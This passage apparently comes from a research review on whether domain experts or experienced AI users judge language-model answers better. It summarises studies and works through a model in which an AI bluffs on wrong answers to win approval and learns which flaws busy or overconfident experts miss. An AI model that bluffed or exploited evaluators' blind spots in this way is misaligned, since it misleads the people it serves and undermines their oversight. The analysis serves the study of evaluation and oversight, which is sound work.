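Erlei and colleagues summarise two of the older studies. In one, by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists made better decisions with an AI assistant when its signal was certain, but failed to revise their beliefs when it was uncertain. In the other, by Reverberi and colleagues, endoscopists rationally combined the AI's advice with their own judgement. Both studies predate current language models, and the doctors worked with systems whose accuracy had been verified in advance.

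Uncertain advice is hard to use even when it is honest, partly because the doctor and the AI look at the same scan. Suppose that disease and health are equally likely beforehand, and that the doctor and the AI each put the chance of disease at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is unrelated, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. If both noticed the same shadow and nothing else, the chance is still 80%. To find the right figure between these two, the doctor needs to know how much the AI's evidence overlaps with hers, which she can't learn from a percentage on the screen.

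An endoscopist who handles this well has shown that she can update on reliable advice, but not that she would notice if the AI began to overstate its findings to win her approval.

### Experts who judge what language models write

Several recent studies ask people with different amounts of knowledge to judge text from language models. These studies don't solve for an equilibrium to compare the judgments with, and they mostly test whether evaluators notice something about the text, such as an error or its origin.

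*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) is the largest study, with 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people. Participants rated news texts on two scales, one for whether a person or a machine had written them and one for whether the news was legitimate or fake. They could not reliably tell machine-written text from human writing, even when it came from small models. But those who described themselves as more expert in the domain judged more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. Political orientation made no significant difference.

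A correlation of 0.35 means that self-rated expertise accounts for about 12% of the variation in accuracy. That is a real advantage, but many people who rate themselves as experts still judge badly. In terms of the example, the study suggests that e is higher for experts. The texts did not adapt to their readers, so the study doesn't show how experts would respond to a sender that knew their e was higher.

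By contrast, self-rated knowledge did not protect people from persuasion in Jones and colleagues' experiments, and familiarity with detective puzzles did not help those who judged manipulated debates. The tasks may explain the difference, since someone reading a news story can compare it with what she knows, while someone talking to an adviser also has to resist an argument directed at her.

Experience did not bring a steady improvement in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared answers to doctors' questions about medication. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each judged 70 answers from physicians and 70 from a chatbot. All three preferred the physicians' answers almost every time, but they disagreed about how many answers contained factual errors:

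| | Beginner | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers flagged as wrong | 46% | 33% | 56% |
| Physicians' answers flagged as wrong | 6% | 7% | 17% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 40 | 26 | 39 |

The expert flagged the most answers of both kinds, but the gap between the two kinds is almost the same for the beginner. The expert may therefore have applied a stricter standard, even though the chatbot's answers alone would make the expert seem the best at finding errors. The flags are the evaluators' own opinions, and we don't know how many were right. The study also seems to have had only one evaluator at each level, so the differences could come from the individuals rather than their expertise.

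Specialists also disagree among themselves. In *Evaluation of the reliability and risks of ChatGPT-4o*, paediatricians and children's lung specialists rated the model's answers to questions about coughs. They generally found the answers trustworthy, but for every answer at least one doctor saw a problem. The researchers did not ask what the problems were, so some may have been matters of taste.

We may learn more from how experts check an answer than from their verdicts. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how ten scholars tested a system that answered questions about research papers. All ten compared its answers with the papers, and one checked whether a claim came from the main text or a figure. But only one of the ten set out to check the citations, though some of the others came across false ones by accident.

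This is a sensible way to find content errors, but a sender could exploit it. An AI trained on these experts' approval would have reason to get the main claims right but little reason to be careful about references. Most of the ten also preferred the system to admit it didn't know rather than give a doubtful answer. That preference could make a sender more honest by rewarding it for not bluffing.

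The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reports that practising teachers are somewhat better at identifying machine-written essays when the quality is high, but often mistake poor GPT-written essays for students' work. Experienced teachers were also more likely to give high marks to the best machine-written essays. Those essays may have deserved the marks, but the finding suggests that experienced readers reward polish.

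### Experience with AI

People who use language models every day have a different kind of knowledge from domain experts. They may know how often the models fail and what the failures look like, which should help them estimate the bluffing rate even on subjects they know little about. There is little evidence on this, and some of it suggests the opposite.

In *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025), participants read descriptions of what software should do, some written by people and some by a language model. Those with more AI expertise were not significantly better at telling the two apart. Participants attributed both kinds of document to AI too often, and the researchers suspect that the human writers' vagueness misled them.

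People who have experience with AI also tend to trust it more. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports that 77% of the 211 patients who called themselves AI experts were confident that AI would improve health care, compared with 49% of all patients. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people who had used AI before were more likely to regard it as a competent source of health advice. Both surveys measured attitudes, and neither checked whether the trust was deserved. People who already like AI may use it more, so the experience may not have caused the trust.

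This kind of general trust affects the evaluator's starting belief. Suppose she has learned from experience that 70% of an AI's answers are correct. That is above her threshold of 2/3, so she should accept every answer without reading the justification, and she earns 0.1 per answer on average. But if she applies this belief, which was accurate for the earlier questions, to harder ones where only half of the answers are correct, she loses 0.5 per answer on average.

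Strategic expertise would help her more. Results from the guessing game described earlier weakly suggest that strong strategic reasoners treat language models differently from human opponents. But players in that game receive no signals, so it can't show whether strong reasoners would discount an AI's claims.

### Why might knowledge fail to help?

Better detection is the most obvious benefit of expertise, and the news study gives it some support. Better detection should help most when the AI has not adjusted to experts, as is probably the case in many specialised fields today for chatbots trained mainly on ordinary users' ratings. If developers train future models on experts' ratings, the models may learn which flaws experts miss, and detection that falls short of the threshold would lose its value.

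Overconfidence could make an expert worse off than a lay person. Suppose both evaluate the script that bluffs on 80% of wrong answers, and both know this rate. The lay evaluator rejects everything and loses nothing. An expert who spots one flaw in five should also reject, because only 61% of the justified answers that look sound to her are correct. But if she believes she spots half of all flaws, she estimates that 71% are correct and accepts them. Over 100 answers she gains 50 and loses 64, a net loss of 14. We can't assume that experts are more overconfident than lay people, though, because the overconfident participants in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment were not experts, and radiologists showed the opposite pattern.

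Time is a more serious problem, because an expert's time costs more. So far, the expert in the example has inspected every justified answer for free. Suppose she spots half of the flaws when she looks, and each inspection costs her 0.05. Inspecting every justified answer would stop all bluffing, but then inspection would find nothing and she would do better to skip it. If an answer is wrong, an inspection has a one-half chance of saving her 2, so its expected value equals the chance that the answer is wrong. In equilibrium, that chance must equal the cost of inspection, so 5% of justified answers are wrong. She inspects 80% of them, because a bluff then gets through 60% of the time and the AI just breaks even by bluffing.

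If her time becomes more valuable and each inspection reduces her payoff by 0.2, she still inspects 80% of justified answers, but 20% of justified answers are now wrong. The AI bluffs on a quarter of its wrong answers instead of about 5%, and her average payoff falls from 0.45 to 0.25. An expert who is too busy to check easily therefore attracts more bluffs, even if she checks as often as before. Loth and colleagues also report that accuracy fell after about 30 judgements in a row, which they attribute to fatigue. Their participants averaged just over two judgements each, so this finding depends on the few who made more than 30.

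Selection makes comparisons between experts and lay people hard to interpret. The lobbyists were volunteers at professional conferences, and the experts in the news study described themselves as experts. Outside the laboratory, experts and lay people also bring different questions to an AI. A doctor can answer routine questions herself and may turn to the AI only for cases she finds difficult, where she is least able to spot a flaw in its answer. Her error rate could then be as high as her patients', even though she would make far fewer errors than they would on the same questions.

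The remaining explanation, that experts' skill doesn't transfer, has the best support in the experiments with professionals. Managers played more strategically when the instructions used the language of their work, and wool buyers followed a rule that made sense only in the wool market. For evaluators of AI, though, familiar surroundings may bring out only part of what they know. A programmer who reviews an agent's patch in her usual editor has the cues she needs to look for faulty code, but nothing on the screen prompts her to ask whether the agent chose its explanation of the patch because earlier reviewers approved of similar ones.
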